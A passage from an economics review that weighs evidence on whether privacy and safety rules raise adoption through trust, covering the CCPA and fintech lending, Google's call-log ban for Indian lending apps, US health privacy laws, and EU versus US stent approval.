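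The effects of the laws are also hard to separate from the effects of changes to the app. Around the same time, the app added controls that let users see and delete their data and opt out of its sale. Users in every state got the new interface, but Californians also got their own pages explaining their rights and a simpler way to opt out. The rise may therefore be a response to the new controls rather than to the laws, which would fit the European evidence that people respond when a company offers them a choice. The difference may not matter much to a lawmaker, because the app probably wouldn't have added the controls without the laws.

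The new interface could also have affected the control group. If publicity about privacy made people in other states more cautious, the estimate would be too high, not too low as Demirci and colleagues argue. For example, if uploads in California stayed the same and uploads elsewhere fell by 3%, the method would show a rise of about 3% in California even though uploads there had not changed. The researchers found no increase in searches for "privacy" in the control states, so this bias may be small.

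Changes in the app's rewards could also explain the effect. Demirci and colleagues found no significant change, but they estimate that a 1.3% rise would explain the whole effect. Only one of their two estimates of the change in average rewards is precise enough to rule out a rise that large.

### A survey that the laws did not cover

The second part of the study uses the Consumer Expenditure Survey, a national survey of household spending. The state laws don't apply to the survey, and it offers respondents no points. After January 2023, the share of spending questions that people in California and Virginia answered rose by 1.45 percentage points, from about 96%. It rose by 3.3 percentage points among those who had answered least. The share of people who raised privacy concerns during the interview fell by 5 percentage points, from about 14%.

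The app's controls and rewards can't explain this, which supports the idea that the laws reassured people generally. Spending in the two states also did not change relative to the other states, so more shopping probably does not explain the increase in uploaded receipts.

This result is open to doubt, however, because the method compares each household with itself, so only households interviewed both before and after 1 January 2023 can reveal an effect. Demirci and colleagues write that the survey follows each household within a single calendar year. If that were strictly true, no household could contribute to the estimate. Presumably some households were interviewed on both sides of the new year, but the result would then depend on them alone. A fall of a third in privacy concerns is also very large for laws that did not apply to the survey.

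### Mortgages in California

A mortgage application reveals far more about a person than a shopping receipt does. *Privacy regulation and fintech lending* (Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 70% of American households had high trust in banks and other traditional institutions to handle their data, but only 30% had high trust in fintechs, which are technology firms that offer financial services. If the CCPA reassured people, fintechs should have gained the most.

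The researchers used about 900,000 mortgage applications from 2018 to 2021 in counties along California's border with Arizona, Nevada and Oregon. They measured how applications to fintechs changed relative to applications to other lenders after January 2020, and compared that change in California with the change across the border.

The first version, *Privacy regulation and fintech lending* (June 2023), reported that the CCPA raised fintechs' market share by 19%. The August draft gives a 14% rise in applications and a gain of two percentage points in market share. If applications to other lenders held steady, those two figures imply that fintechs started with about 18% of the market, so their share grew by roughly 11%. The abstract of the final article, *Privacy Regulation and Fintech Lending* in *Management Science*, gives no figure for market share and focuses more on interest rates, defaults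 and the number of loans fintechs made.

| | August 2023 draft | Appendix to the final article |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to fintechs | +14% | +13% |
| Mortgages made by fintechs | Rose | +10% |
| Fintechs' interest rates | −0.08 percentage points | −0.04 percentage points |

All these changes are relative to other lenders, including banks, and to neighbouring states. The effect on applications remained, but the effect on interest rates halved.

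Doerr and colleagues attribute the lower rates to better screening. In their account, applicants who feel protected share more information, which fintechs use to identify risky borrowers and offer the others better rates. Consistent with this, fintechs rejected more applicants, varied their rates more between borrowers, and relied more often on non-standard credit scores. However, the researchers inferred the increase in data sharing from the lenders' behaviour and did not observe it directly.

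Gupta and colleagues studied the same law in the same market and found that the CCPA raised the average bank's expenses by $880,000 a quarter. Lenders passed this on to borrowers. Mortgage rates in California rose by 0.048 percentage points relative to neighbouring states, which adds about $4,350 to the lifetime cost of an average mortgage. Bank lending fell by 3.4% relative to lending by other lenders. Gupta and colleagues argue that the law burdens banks more because they keep more of their loans and hold more personal information, while other lenders sell most of their loans and pass on the legal risk.

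Fintechs might therefore have gained ground because the law hurt banks, a supply response that needs no change in trust. In the final article, Doerr and colleagues deal with this objection fairly well by leaving banks out of the main control group and adding them only in the appendix, so the main results compare fintechs with other non-bank lenders. Higher costs for banks can't easily explain why fintechs gained on those lenders too.

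Both studies can be right, because Doerr and colleagues measured only the gap between fintechs' interest rates and those of their competitors. Suppose rates in California rose by 0.048 points at most lenders, and fintechs' rates fell by 0.041 points relative to those lenders' rates. Fintech customers would then have paid about the same as before, and other borrowers would have paid more.

The pandemic is also a complication, because it began only two months after the law took effect and gave people a reason to apply online. Doerr and colleagues adjusted for how badly it hit each area, and they point out that a rush of applicants should have raised fintechs' rates, but the rates fell.

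More people got mortgages from fintechs, so completed use rose, though most of them would presumably have borrowed from another lender otherwise. The CCPA also let lenders use whatever data applicants were willing to give, but a rule that cuts off the data can reduce lending, as Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in India.

### Telling people about the law

If trust explains the gains, telling people about the CCPA should make them more willing to share. In *Nothing to hide?*, Armantier, Doerr and colleagues (2024) tested this with a January 2022 survey of 1,106 Americans. A random half read a short description of the law and rated how much it would increase their confidence in online services. Everyone then chose the smallest bonus, from $20 to $5,000, they would accept for giving a credit card company a year of their bank transactions. Those who had read the description chose as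 if the law applied in their state.

The paper's abstract says that privacy regulation can increase people's willingness to share, but on average, reading a description of the law had no effect on the bonus people asked for. The effect appears only when readers are divided by their opinion of the law. Those who agreed that it would give them confidence asked for less than people who had not read about it, and those who disagreed asked for more.

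This split is much weaker evidence than the random test. Nobody asked the other half of the sample whether they agreed, so the researchers can't compare believers who read the description with believers who did not. People who think well of a privacy law may already be more relaxed about sharing data. For location and social media data, even the believers asked for about as much as people who had read nothing.

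The description narrowed the gap in trust between banks and fintechs by about 0.2 points, from 1.1, on a seven-point scale. This supports the trust argument slightly more than the German experiment, which found no measurable effect. But the method measures only the difference between the two kinds of firm, so the gap may have narrowed because trust in banks fell.

The bonuses also show that people's survey answers can differ greatly from their behaviour. About 58% of respondents wanted at least $2,500 for a year of bank transactions, while the app's users shared their shopping records for points worth a tenth of a cent each. Bank records are more sensitive, but such a large difference suggests that the survey amounts are not what people would actually require.

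### Conflicting evidence on the 2020 law

The mortgage study depends on the CCPA having made Californians more willing to share data in 2020. Demirci and colleagues looked for that effect in the Consumer Expenditure Survey and found no significant effect on how many questions people answered or how often they raised privacy concerns.

Lack of awareness doesn't seem to explain this. Doerr and colleagues report that searches for "CCPA" in California rose steeply in late 2019, and that about 70% of 1,500 Californians surveyed had seen a notice of their rights. Both results could still hold, because people may need reassurance about an unfamiliar lender but not about a government survey. The pandemic could also have disrupted the government survey in 2020 and hidden a small effect.

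But that explanation makes the 2023 result harder to understand. If Californians did not need reassurance about the survey in 2020, it is odd that their privacy concerns fell so sharply three years later, when the CPRA extended rights they already had. Demirci and colleagues argue that the CPRA was a much stronger law, but concerns began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, before regulators started enforcing it in July. A coincidental change in how interviews went in California would produce the same pattern.

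Virginia's 2023 law was its first general privacy law, so if the laws themselves reassured people, the effect should be larger there than in California. Because the study pools the two states, it can't show whether the effect was larger in Virginia.

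## Google's ban on call records and loan applications in India

Unlike lenders in California, Indian lending apps lost a source of data outright in January 2019, when Google stopped most Android apps from reading call records. *When Privacy Protects but Excludes*, by Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, uses one large lender's records of who applied, who got a loan and who repaid. Applications rose by about 26% and the approval rate fell by about a quarter, so the lender probably made slightly fewer loans than it would have without the rule.

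### How the lender used call records

The lender, founded in 2016, makes unsecured loans of about $120 to $3,600 through a phone app, with terms of 15 days to 18 months. The average interest rate in the study is about 40% a year, and one borrower in five defaults, meaning they fall at least 90 days behind. About 92% of applications came from Android phones.

These borrowers had no collateral, so the lender relied on their relationships instead. It used call records to identify a borrower's parents, spouse, friends and colleagues, whom collectors could call if the borrower fell behind. Borrowers knew this, which gave them a reason to repay even if collectors never called. The lender told the researchers that it did not use these contacts to decide whom to approve.

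Before the rule, borrowers with more contacts in their phones defaulted less. Agarwal and colleagues report that a 1% longer contact list lowers the chance of default by six or seven percentage points, but they misread their regression, which uses the logarithm of the number of contacts. The correct figure is about 0.07 points, and a list twice as long is associated with a default rate four or five points lower. Some of that gap may not be due to the threat, since people with many contacts may also have steadier jobs.

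### When the rule took effect

Agarwal and colleagues write that Google imposed the rule on 1 January 2019 without notice, but Google's own posts describe a slower process. Bankhead (2018), a product director at Google Play, announced on 8 October that only a phone's default calling app could read call logs, and that Google would start enforcing this after 90 days. In a follow-up on 14 January, *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*, Bankhead (2019) wrote that Google had emailed the affected developers, had given some developers until 9 March and would remove apps over the next few weeks.

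The lender therefore had almost three months to prepare, and may have chosen the 1 January date. Android and iPhone applicants followed similar trends until December, so the data show no sign that it adapted early. But if the lender did choose the date, it may have made other changes that day, so the study needs its control group, the lender's iPhone users, whom Google's rule did not affect.

### More applications but not more loans

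The main estimates compare Android and iPhone applications from the same area and month and for the same loan purpose, using about 200,000 applications from the six months before and after the rule.

| | Effect of the rule on Android users |
|---|---|
| Applications | +26% |
| Approval rate | −16 to −18 percentage points |
| Default rate on approved loans | No detectable change |
| Interest rate | +0.2 to +0.4 percentage points, from about 40% |
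| Length of loans | No detectable change |

The lender kept its default rate steady by turning down more people. Applications rose 26%, but the approval rate fell by about a quarter, relative to an average of 66%. We can therefore estimate that about 5% fewer people got loans (1.26 × 0.75 ≈ 0.95).

This is only a rough indication, because it multiplies two estimates that are weighted differently. The 26% is an average that counts small groups of applications equally, and half of those groups contain two applications or fewer, while the approval estimate counts each application equally. The 26% is also a coefficient from a regression on logarithms, and the exact rise is 29%.

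The choice of baseline matters more, because the 66% average approval rate combines two very different periods. The lender approved 95.6% of applications before the rule and 40.5% afterwards.

| Baseline approval rate | Relative fall in approvals | Loans made, for every 100 without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 65.9%, the average for the whole year | 25% | 95 |
| 95.6%, the rate before the rule | 17% | 104 |
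| 56.9%, the later rate plus the 16.4 points lost to the rule | 29% | 90 |

The third row is the most defensible because it compares what happened with what the lender would have done in the same months without the rule. Whichever baseline is used, loans changed much less than applications rose.

Agarwal and colleagues also ran a test on Android users alone, comparing the days just before and after 1 January. Applications rose by only 3% to 6%, while the approval rate fell by 25 to 29 percentage points from 95.6%, which implies about a quarter fewer loans. The test has no control group, and people may borrow differently around New Year's Day anyway. But it suggests that the supply of loans fell at once, while most of the extra demand, if it was real, came later.

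The approval rate fell by 55 percentage points, and Google's rule accounts for only about 16 of those points in the main estimate. The rest came from either a general tightening by the lender or a change in the kinds of loans people asked for. The lender may have rewritten its approval policy for everyone when it lost the call records, since 92% of its applications came from Android phones. In that case, the rule also reduced approvals for iPhone users, and the 16-point estimate is too small.

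### Why applications rose

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the extra applications to people who value their privacy. They add that demand must have risen by more than applications did, because some people would not have applied if they expected the lender to reject them. If they are right, the result is good evidence for the trust-for-adoption argument. It also fits the European finding that people respond to what they see when they use a service, since applicants presumably noticed that the app had stopped asking for their call records.

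The study does not rule out other explanations. Rejections had become much more common, and the study counts applications rather than people, so someone who applied again after a rejection was counted twice. Google's rule also covered every app on its store, so other lending apps lost access to call records too. If they rejected more people, some would have applied to this lender instead.

The ban could also have made the loans more attractive for a reason other than privacy. People who doubt they can repay have less to lose if the lender cannot call their employer. Applicants' average income and credit score did not fall, but neither measures whether an applicant expected to miss a payment.

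At least early on, the extra applications seem to have come from existing customers. The share of applicants who had never had a loan from the lender fell by about five points between the month before 1 January and the month after. It should have risen if the rule had won over people who had been afraid to use the app. Newcomers made up about 36% of applicants over the whole year, and total applications rose by only 3% between the two months, so the number of newcomers probably fell by about a tenth.

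### Who lost access to loans

The lender reduced approvals most for the people it knew least about. The table shows how much more approvals fell for each group of Android users than for everyone else in the month after the rule.

| Group | Extra fall in approvals (percentage points) | After accounting for the other characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| First-time applicants | 25.1 | 23.6 |
| Historically disadvantaged castes | 8.3 | 3.8 |
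| Younger half of applicants | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| Lower-income half of applicants | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Women | 2.8 (not significant) | 1.7 (not significant) |
| Low credit scores | 0.8 (not significant) | 1.8 (not significant) |

Much of the loss among poorer and lower-caste applicants therefore came from other characteristics, such as being new to the lender. Being new mattered most, but the size of its effect is uncertain, since a week-by-week version of the analysis puts the extra fall at 10.6 points instead of 25.1. "Lower-income" also means lower-income relative to other applicants. The median applicant earned ₹32,000 a month (about $385), and 86% had been to college, so the study provides little evidence about the poorest Indians.

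Surprisingly, the ban did not hurt people with low credit scores more than others, even though a lender that can no longer pressure people to repay should become stricter with those who have repaid badly in the past. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the call records mattered mainly when the lender had no repayment history to rely on.

### The effect on later borrowing

A rejection matters less if the applicant can borrow elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues linked the applicants to India's national credit records and checked whether they had obtained any formal credit by the end of 2022. Android users who applied after the rule were 2.2 percentage points less likely to have obtained it, against an average of about 43%.

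The 2.2-point loss is an average over all Android applicants, most of whom would have received the same decision from the lender with or without the rule. The rule changed the decision for only about 16.4 in every 100. If those applicants account for the whole loss, they lost an average of 2.24 ÷ 0.164, or about 13.7 points each. The paper's abstract reports this second figure, which estimates how much an approval benefits an applicant on the margin of getting a loan.

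The 13.7-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 2 to 25 points. It also assumes that the rule affected later credit only through this lender's decisions, which is doubtful because other apps lost the same data just as people who applied after 1 January were looking for loans. About 70% of the lender's borrowers come back for another loan. If the credit records include those repeat loans, as one passage of the paper implies, part of the effect is borrowers returning to the same app rather than moving up to a bank.

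### The welfare model

To compare the gain in privacy with the loss of credit, Agarwal and colleagues built a model in which people decide whether to apply, the lender decides whom to approve, and borrowers repay or default. If people cared only about the loan, a lower chance of approval would reduce applications. Applications rose instead, so the researchers assumed that people also benefit when the lender cannot see their calls, and set the size of that benefit to match the observed rise.

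The model estimates the value of keeping call records private at ₹6,435 (about $77), or 14.3% of a month's income. This is high, given that the median applicant asked for a loan of only ₹10,000. Because the estimate is a residual, it also includes any other reason for the rise in applications, such as people reapplying. The model matches the 5.7% rise from the short test. Matching the 26% rise instead would imply an even higher value.

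| Source of the change | Borrowers' welfare | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Value of privacy | +0.54% | |
| More applications | +0.02% | +4.8% |
| Fewer approvals | −0.03% | −8.4% |
| Less profit per loan | | −11.5% |
| Total | +0.53% | −15.0% |

The two totals are not comparable. The borrowers' figure is a percentage of their total utility, which the model calculates from the logarithm of income, so its size depends on the unit of money. If the researchers had measured income in thousands of rupees, the same gain would have been about three times as large. The relative size of the parts is more informative. The loss from fewer approvals is roughly ₹300 per potential borrower, about one-eighteenth of the gain from privacy.

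That average combines a privacy gain, which the model assigns equally to everyone, including people who never apply, with a loss that falls only on people the lender now rejects. The model counts the value of the loan they missed but omits the later credit that the same paper shows they lost.

The largest part of the lender's loss is uncertain too. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lower profit per loan to more defaults, although they found no rise in defaults on the loans the lender made. Their figure makes sense only as an estimate of what would have happened if the lender had kept lending to the same people. Even that estimate depends on the assumption that the threat explains the whole link between contacts and repayment.

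The totals also change between versions of the paper. UCLA Anderson Review's *Privacy Comes at a Cost for Fintech Borrowers* reports a gain of 0.23% to 0.60% for borrowers, a 20% to 23% fall in the lender's profit, and a privacy value of 20.8% to 36.3% of monthly income. Borrowers gain and the lender loses in every version, but the size of both effects is uncertain.

### From one app to a law

The study covers one lender and a rule set by a private company. The lender complied because Google could remove its app, whereas many European websites resumed tracking once regulators failed to fine them. The Indian case resembles a strictly enforced law more closely than most of the evidence on the GDPR does. It also differs from the case of California, where Doerr and colleagues found that fintechs rejected more applicants but still made more mortgages after the state's law.

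Calling a borrower's relatives was also an extreme practice. A rule that stops it removes a much greater source of fear than most privacy rules do, so the rise in applications is probably near the upper end of what such rules can achieve. The loss in supply is probably also near the upper end, because few businesses depend as heavily on one kind of data as these lenders did.

Google's 2018 announcement covered call logs and text messages but did not mention contact lists, and harassment by other lending apps continued. Business Standard reported that Telangana's state government wrote to India's central bank after three borrowers died by suicide over alleged harassment by recovery agents. The state counted 900 criminal cases related to fraudulent loan apps in 2022, up from 61 the year before. The central bank barred lending apps from reading contact lists, call logs and files in 2022. The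 apps may still use the camera, microphone or location once, with consent, when someone signs up, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Digital lending has continued on a large scale since the central bank's ban. Non-bank digital lenders approved 34 million loans between April and June 2026, according to Business Standard's *Personal loan sanctions hit Rs 2.99 trillion in Q1FY27* (2026). There is no control group, so it is unclear whether the ban reduced lending.

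The central bank has since written rules about how lenders behave, rather than what data they hold. Hindustan Times' *No threats, abuses or social media harassment* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 the rules will prohibit threats, abuse and harassment on social media during loan recovery. Such rules would let lenders keep data that they use for harmless purposes. But if the lender in the study approved risky applicants because it could threaten to embarrass them, banning the threats would prevent those applicants from getting loans, just as banning the data did.

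## American health privacy laws, hospital records and genetic tests

Like India's central bank, American states have tried limiting both what data organisations can obtain and how they can use it, in this case medical data. Federal law sets a minimum standard of privacy, and states have added stricter rules in different forms and at different times. Researchers can therefore compare states with and without a rule, which they could not do within the EU after GDPR. They can also measure adoption directly by counting the hospitals that installed electronic records and the patients who took genetic tests.

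### Why hospitals follow their neighbours

Electronic medical records let hospitals store patient information on computers and send it to other providers. By 2005 only 41% of US hospitals had a basic system. In *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, the economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker (2008) used data on 2,910 hospitals to examine whether state privacy laws had slowed adoption. About half the states had laws that barred hospitals from giving patient information to outsiders without the patient's prior authorisation.

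Health privacy laws matter for adoption because hospitals buy electronic record systems partly to exchange records. Doctors can look up an unconscious patient's allergies only if the hospital that holds the record has a system that can send it. Each hospital that joins makes the system more useful to neighbouring hospitals, which economists call a network effect.

Suppose a system costs $1 million, and five hospitals in a town consider buying it one after another. Each values it for its own use and for the ability to exchange records with other hospitals that have it. Without a privacy law, each hospital it can exchange records with adds $60,000 to the system's value. A law that makes exchange harder cuts this to $40,000.

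| Hospital | Value for its own use | Value when it decides, without the law | Value when it decides, with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,050,000 | $1,050,000 (buys) | $1,050,000 (buys) |
| B | $950,000 | $1,010,000 (buys) | $990,000 |
| C | $900,000 | $1,020,000 (buys) | $940,000 |
| D | $850,000 | $1,030,000 (buys) | $890,000 |
| E | $800,000 | $1,040,000 (buys) | $840,000 |

The law takes away only a third of the value of exchange, but adoption falls from five hospitals to one. Once B stays out, C has one partner instead of two, so it stays out too, and the same happens with each remaining hospital.

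Miller and Tucker found that in states without a hospital privacy law, one more local hospital with electronic records raised a hospital's chance of adopting them by about 7%. They found no significant effect in states with such a law. Because neighbouring hospitals may be similarly inclined to adopt technology, the researchers looked for features of the neighbours, such as belonging to a chain spread over several regions, that would affect the neighbours' decisions but not the hospital's own.

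Privacy laws also weakened hospitals' tendency to buy software that could exchange data with systems already installed nearby. The influence of neighbours who had bought from vendors committed to common standards fell by 32%, and the influence of neighbours who had bought from Meditech, a large vendor with a closed system, fell by 67%. A shared taste for technology among neighbouring hospitals can't easily explain why they copied each other less where a privacy law applied.

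The laws' complete removal of the network effect is less certain. The estimate for states with a law is imprecise, and its 95% range includes the modest positive effect found with a simpler method. When Miller and Tucker combined all their data in one model, privacy laws reduced a neighbour's influence by only 27% to 32%.

### How much the laws reduced adoption

Miller and Tucker's main estimate is that privacy laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by 24%. A simple comparison of states, however, shows slightly higher adoption where there was a law. Those states were also richer and more populous, so their hospitals may have bought more technology anyway.

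To avoid this problem, the researchers used only the differences in law that they could predict from how much residents valued privacy. They measured this by how many people had joined the national "Do Not Call" list, which blocks telemarketers, and by whether state legislators had opposed federal rules on identity documents. Because these measures don't change over time, the 24% figure comes from comparing states in 2005, not from tracking adoption before and after a law passed.

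The size of the effect is also unclear. The draft gives 24% in its summary and 27% in its analysis, but its statistical model has a coefficient of −0.6, which is about 23 percentage points at an adoption rate of 41%. If 41 of every 100 hospitals would have had electronic records without the law, a fall of 24% leaves 31 and a fall of 24 points leaves 17. The version published in 2009 puts the effect at 11% in each three-year period and 24% overall, according to Health Imaging's *Management Science: State privacy rules reduce EMR sharing by 24%*.

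The method assumes that residents' taste for privacy affects hospitals only through the law. That is doubtful, because people who dislike telemarketers may also dislike having their medical records on a network, and hospitals may respond to that even without a law. Miller and Tucker checked their method on intensive-care monitors, which spread at about the same pace as electronic records but rarely store or send data, and found that the laws had no significant effect on them. This makes it less likely that hospitals in privacy-minded states just buy less technology. It doesn't rule out that hospitals respond directly to patients' privacy concerns, because patients have little reason to worry about monitors that rarely store or send data.

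According to Computerwoche's *Privacy rules slow adoption of electronic medical records*, Deven McGraw, who directed a health privacy project, objected that the study used old data. Soon afterwards, the federal government's 2009 stimulus package set aside $19.2 billion for electronic records, and by 2019 virtually all hospitals had them, according to Health Populi's *The Promise of Digital Health and the Privacy Perils* (2019). The state laws therefore delayed adoption rather than preventing it.

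### What the delay may have cost

A delay can still harm patients. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Can Health Care Information Technology Save Babies?*, followed US counties over 12 years and found that when an additional 10% of births took place in hospitals with electronic records, 16 fewer newborns died per 100,000 live births.

We can combine this with the hospital study to roughly estimate how many newborn deaths a privacy law causes. Suppose a state has 100,000 births a year, 41% of them in hospitals that would have electronic records without the law. If the law lowers that share by 24%, or about ten percentage points, around 16 more newborns die each year. If it lowers the share by 24 percentage points, about 38 more die.

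Miller and Tucker (2017), in *Frontiers of Health Policy*, explain that the gains came from high-risk births. One example is placenta previa, in which the placenta covers the cervix. An ultrasound can detect it months before the birth, but the result helps only if the staff on duty have it when labour starts. Electronic records did not reduce deaths caused by genetic defects. The gains were largest for less educated mothers and those whose first language was not English, perhaps because they found it harder to tell staff about earlier problems. Miller and Tucker estimate the cost at $531,000 per life saved.

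The estimate is probably too high for the whole country. HealthExec's *Study: EMRs could lower infant mortality* reported that a complete switch to electronic records would save 6,400 infants a year. That is more than a third of the about 18,000 newborns who were dying each year, although most births gained nothing from the records. In studies of other patients, Agha found little effect on deaths among the elderly, and McCullough and colleagues found gains only in hospitals with very sick patients.

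Miller and Tucker also did not estimate what preventing privacy breaches is worth to patients, so these deaths are only one side of the comparison. They mention a California medical group whose records on nearly 200,000 patients appeared for sale on the classified advertising site Craigslist, and a New York hospital whose employees made 1,500 unauthorised attempts to open a famous athlete's file.

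### Funding and consent together

If privacy rules reduce adoption partly by making exchange expensive, public money might offset that effect. Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*, tested this with health information exchanges, the regional networks for sharing patient records. They used half-yearly data from 2004 to 2009 to compare how likely health care markets were to have a planned or working exchange under different state laws.

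| | No rule requiring patients' consent | Rule requiring patients' consent |
|---|---|---|
| **No state funding or other incentive** | The baseline | Privacy rules alone could reduce the number of exchanges, planned and working |
| **State funding or other incentive** | No net rise in working exchanges | Net rise in working exchanges |

Only states that both paid for exchanges and required consent saw a net rise (bottom row). This is surprising because, if consent rules were only a burden, states that paid without requiring consent should have done best. Organisers of exchanges in the states that did both also reported less concern about privacy than organisers elsewhere.

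One plausible explanation is that funding pays for the systems that record patients' choices, and the consent rule makes clear when a hospital can legally share a record. If so, the rule reassured hospitals at least as much as patients. However, states chose their own laws, and those that both funded an exchange and wrote detailed rules for it may have been states where hospitals were already keen to cooperate.

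A working exchange may also have few users. Third Way's *A Lifetime Electronic Health Record for Every American* says that many exchanges struggled to attract doctors and hospitals, and that in one survey about half the states had trouble making theirs financially sustainable as the initial federal money ran out. A later study in EHRIntelligence's *Can State Policy Levers Catalyze Health Information Exchange Use?* provides better evidence on use. It found that state data protection policies raised the use of exchanges by 18% where protection was less costly. Laws on patient participation raised it by 16%.

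Besides privacy concerns, some hospitals seem to withhold records to avoid losing patients. Miller and Tucker found that hospitals in larger groups shared more data within the group but less with other hospitals nearby. This pattern was stronger where patients' insurance made it easier for them to go elsewhere.

### Three kinds of law on genetic tests

A genetic test can show that someone has a high risk of cancer, and a patient may fear that an insurer or employer will find out. *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine and Genetic Testing* (Miller and Tucker, 2015) compared how three kinds of state law affected how many people took such tests. The study used 81,543 answers to a national health survey from 2000, 2005 and 2010, and compared changes in testing in states that changed their laws with those in states that did not. Overall, 0.54% of respondents had taken a genetic test for cancer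 risk.

*Management Science* published the article after this draft. The table compares the draft's estimates with the figures MIT News reported in *How privacy policies affect genetic testing* when the article was published. The draft's percentages are calculated from the 0.54% average.

| Kind of law | Draft, percentage points | Draft, relative change | MIT News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and consent: people must agree before anyone tests them or obtains their genetic data | −0.45 | −83% | −69% |
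| Bans on discrimination by insurers or employers | +0.08 (not significant) | | Negligible |
| Control over onward disclosure: nobody can pass the data on without consent, or the patient owns them | +0.37 | +69% | +83% |

The directions agree, but the two sizes are swapped. Either the final estimates happened to come out that way or someone mixed them up.

The effect sizes are very uncertain because only about 440 people in the whole sample had taken a genetic test. In the draft, the 95% range for notice and consent runs from a fall of 36% to a fall of more than 100%, which is impossible. The range for control over disclosure runs from a rise of 10% to a rise of 127%.

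States often passed consent laws and disclosure laws together. Miller and Tucker found no effect when they looked at disclosure laws alone, and the rise in testing appeared only once they accounted for consent laws. Adding the two estimates suggests that testing would barely change in a state with both laws (−0.45 + 0.37 = −0.08 points). The GDPR also combines consent with control, which may help explain why its net effect on trust is so hard to find.

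Miller and Tucker also checked whether the laws merely coincided with a growing interest in health care. The genetic laws had no significant effect on flu shots or HIV tests, which genetic privacy should not influence. The effects on genetic testing were larger among people who had heard of it and among those who guarded their privacy in other ways, such as by refusing to answer a question about HIV tests.

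### Patients' fears and hospitals' costs

Notice and consent laws reduced testing partly because fewer hospitals offered it. Using a separate survey of hospitals from 2003 to 2010, Miller and Tucker estimated that these laws reduced the share of hospital systems offering genetic tests by 1.6 percentage points from an average of 16%, a fall of about a tenth. Even the smallest plausible fall in testing is about three times as large. The rest of the fall in testing presumably came from patients, because a consent form can alarm them by describing a risk they can do nothing about.

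More people took genetic tests under laws giving patients control over disclosure, although the number of hospitals offering the tests did not measurably increase. This strongly supports the argument that regulation raises adoption through trust. The study covers tests in hospitals, where patients usually see a counsellor first, so people who buy a DNA kit to use at home may respond differently.

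Bans on discrimination address the fear most directly, so their lack of a measured effect is surprising. Patients may not know about the bans, or may doubt that anyone can catch an insurer breaking them. A ban may also not cover the organisation a patient worries about. The 2008 federal law against genetic discrimination restricts employers and health insurers, whereas state bans can also cover life, disability and long-term care insurers, according to Miller and Tucker. The data can't rule out an effect, however. About 89% of respondents already lived under a ban, which left few states without one for comparison, and the 95% range for the effect runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of about two-thirds.

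Consent rules differ across these studies. In genetic testing, requiring people's consent before a test discouraged testing, while letting them decide who could see the result afterwards encouraged it. Consent rules for health information exchanges are closer to the second kind, since they govern whether a hospital can share a record that already exists. This could explain why they helped exchanges when states also paid for them, while requiring consent before a genetic test deterred people from taking it.

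### When limits on disclosure raise use

The direction of the effect therefore depends on both the kind of rule and the technology it applies to. In the genetic study, states with general health privacy laws that limited disclosure, much like those in the hospital study, had more genetic testing (+0.30 points) and more HIV testing (+2.4 points, from an average of 35%). But hospitals adopted fewer electronic records under such laws. Limits on disclosure make a records system less useful to the hospital deciding whether to buy it, because exchange is part of what it pays for, but they reassure patients deciding whether to take a test, who fear that the result will be passed on.

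Part of this contrast may come from the methods. The hospital result turns negative only after adjusting for residents' preference for privacy, and the genetic study did not adjust for it. Some rules on medical data have also increased hospitals' adoption of electronic records. Miller (2022), in *Privacy of Digital Health Information*, cites work by Baker and colleagues on state laws that cap what providers can charge for copies of paper records. Hospitals in states with a cap adopted more electronic records, perhaps because they could no longer recover the full cost of copying paper.

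## Medical device approval: a safety rule compared across countries

Safety rules for medical devices govern whether a company can sell a product, unlike the laws on hospital records and genetic tests, which governed who could see patients' information. The tests these rules require keep some products off the market and delay others, which lowers use. But the tests also produce information about which products work, and doctors may use a product more when tests show that it works.

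### Earlier access with less evidence

A coronary stent is a small metal mesh tube that doctors insert into a narrowed heart artery. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared stent use in the US and five European countries from 2004 to 2013, using monthly records from 788 hospitals. In the US, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new stent was safe and effective, which usually required a large randomised trial. In the EU, the company needed a certificate of safety and performance from a "notified body", a private organisation the company chose, and a smaller trial was usually enough.

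| | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Stents with a published trial before launch | 86% | 20% |
| Median number of patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Median time in those trials | 28 months | 19 months |
| Stents on sale in an average month | 11 | 39 |

Stents that reached both markets went on sale in the EU an average of 10 months earlier, or 17 months earlier if they had a drug coating to limit scar tissue. In an average month, 49% of the stents European doctors implanted were not on sale in the US at the time, and 23% never would be.

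Grennan and Town found no sign that unsafe stents reached European patients, probably because the EU and the US checked engineering and manufacturing in similar detail. The evidence on other devices is disputed. The Boston Consulting Group found no difference in recalls between devices sold in the EU and the US. The FDA replied with 12 devices that the EU had approved but the FDA had not. Four had seriously harmed patients and the other eight would have failed the FDA's test of effectiveness, but 12 cases can't show how common such failures were.

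### What the trials told doctors

European hospitals were already using some stents while American trials of them were still running, so Grennan and Town could check whether European doctors responded to the results. Over a typical stent's first two years in Europe, the ratio of patients who received it to patients who received no stent rose about 2.7-fold if the stent was in an American trial and about 1.6-fold if it was not. Use of the stents in trials also became much less erratic, as we would expect if doctors were learning how good those stents were.

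More information could also reduce use. Early results for a stent called CoStar were promising, but the full American trial showed that it was less effective than existing stents, and its European market share collapsed.

The gap between the two groups of stents is not statistically significant by itself. The evidence is stronger in Grennan and Town's full model, which accounts for prices and competing products. In that model, American trials clearly reduced doctors' uncertainty, while doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary hospital use. Doctors showed no such learning about artery-opening balloons, which faced similar rules on both continents, so marketing by American-linked companies is unlikely to explain the pattern.

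Doctors learned so little from implanting stents because nobody was systematically linking the stents to patients' later health, and a single hospital sees few cases. Suppose 5% of patients with one stent need a repeat procedure, compared with 10% for another. In a hospital that gives each stent to 50 patients, the worse one will do at least as well as the better one about 22% of the time. In a trial that divides 1,313 patients evenly between them, that would happen less than once in a thousand times.

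Stent manufacturers don't seem to have known how good their products were either. In the lemons model, sellers know the quality of what they sell, so a rule only has to make them reveal it, whereas the stent trials produced information that nobody had.

### How long testing should last

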